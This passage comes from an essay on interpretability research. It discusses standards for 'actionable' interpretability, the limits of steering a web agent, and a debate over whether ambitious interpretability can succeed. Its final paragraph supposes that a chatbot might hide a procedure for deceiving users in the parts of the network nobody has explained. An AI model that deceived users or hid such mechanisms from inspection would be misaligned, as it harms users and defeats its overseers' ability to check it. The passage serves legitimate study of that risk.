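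Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, also want to judge explanations by their use, but as a standard for a whole field. They call work actionable if its findings guide decisions outside interpretability research that people would not otherwise have made. They ask how precisely the work describes the action and how well anyone has tested it. They don't demand this of every study, and they count the original work on indirect object identification as exploratory research that later work needs. They also argue that using an explanation helps check whether it is true, because an explanation is less likely to be an artefact of the method if people can use it to change a model in the intended way. But methods based on a model's internals have to be compared fairly with prompting and further training, which often control the model better.

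The web agent shows the weakness of relying on use alone. Steering corrected most of its errors until the list changed format, and without an account of the mechanism, nobody could have predicted which changes would matter. The bracket networks show that a more detailed account can fail in the same way, so these cases support wider testing at least as much as deeper explanation.

Others doubt that the larger programme can succeed. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version is "probably dead" because the technical and practical barriers are too great. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a long-standing critic, who had deliberately left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". Another commenter objected to the team's reasoning, arguing that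 Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that researchers who pursue only what should pay off within ten years may never make such discoveries. A third replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps.

The case for a complete explanation is strongest when the goal is to show that a mechanism is absent. A partial explanation can establish that a chatbot uses a certain procedure to track beliefs, whatever the rest of the network does, but it can't rule out a procedure for deceiving users, which might be in the unexplained part. Orgad and colleagues, who favour practical standards, ask whether anyone could credibly claim that a model has no such procedure without understanding how it makes decisions.
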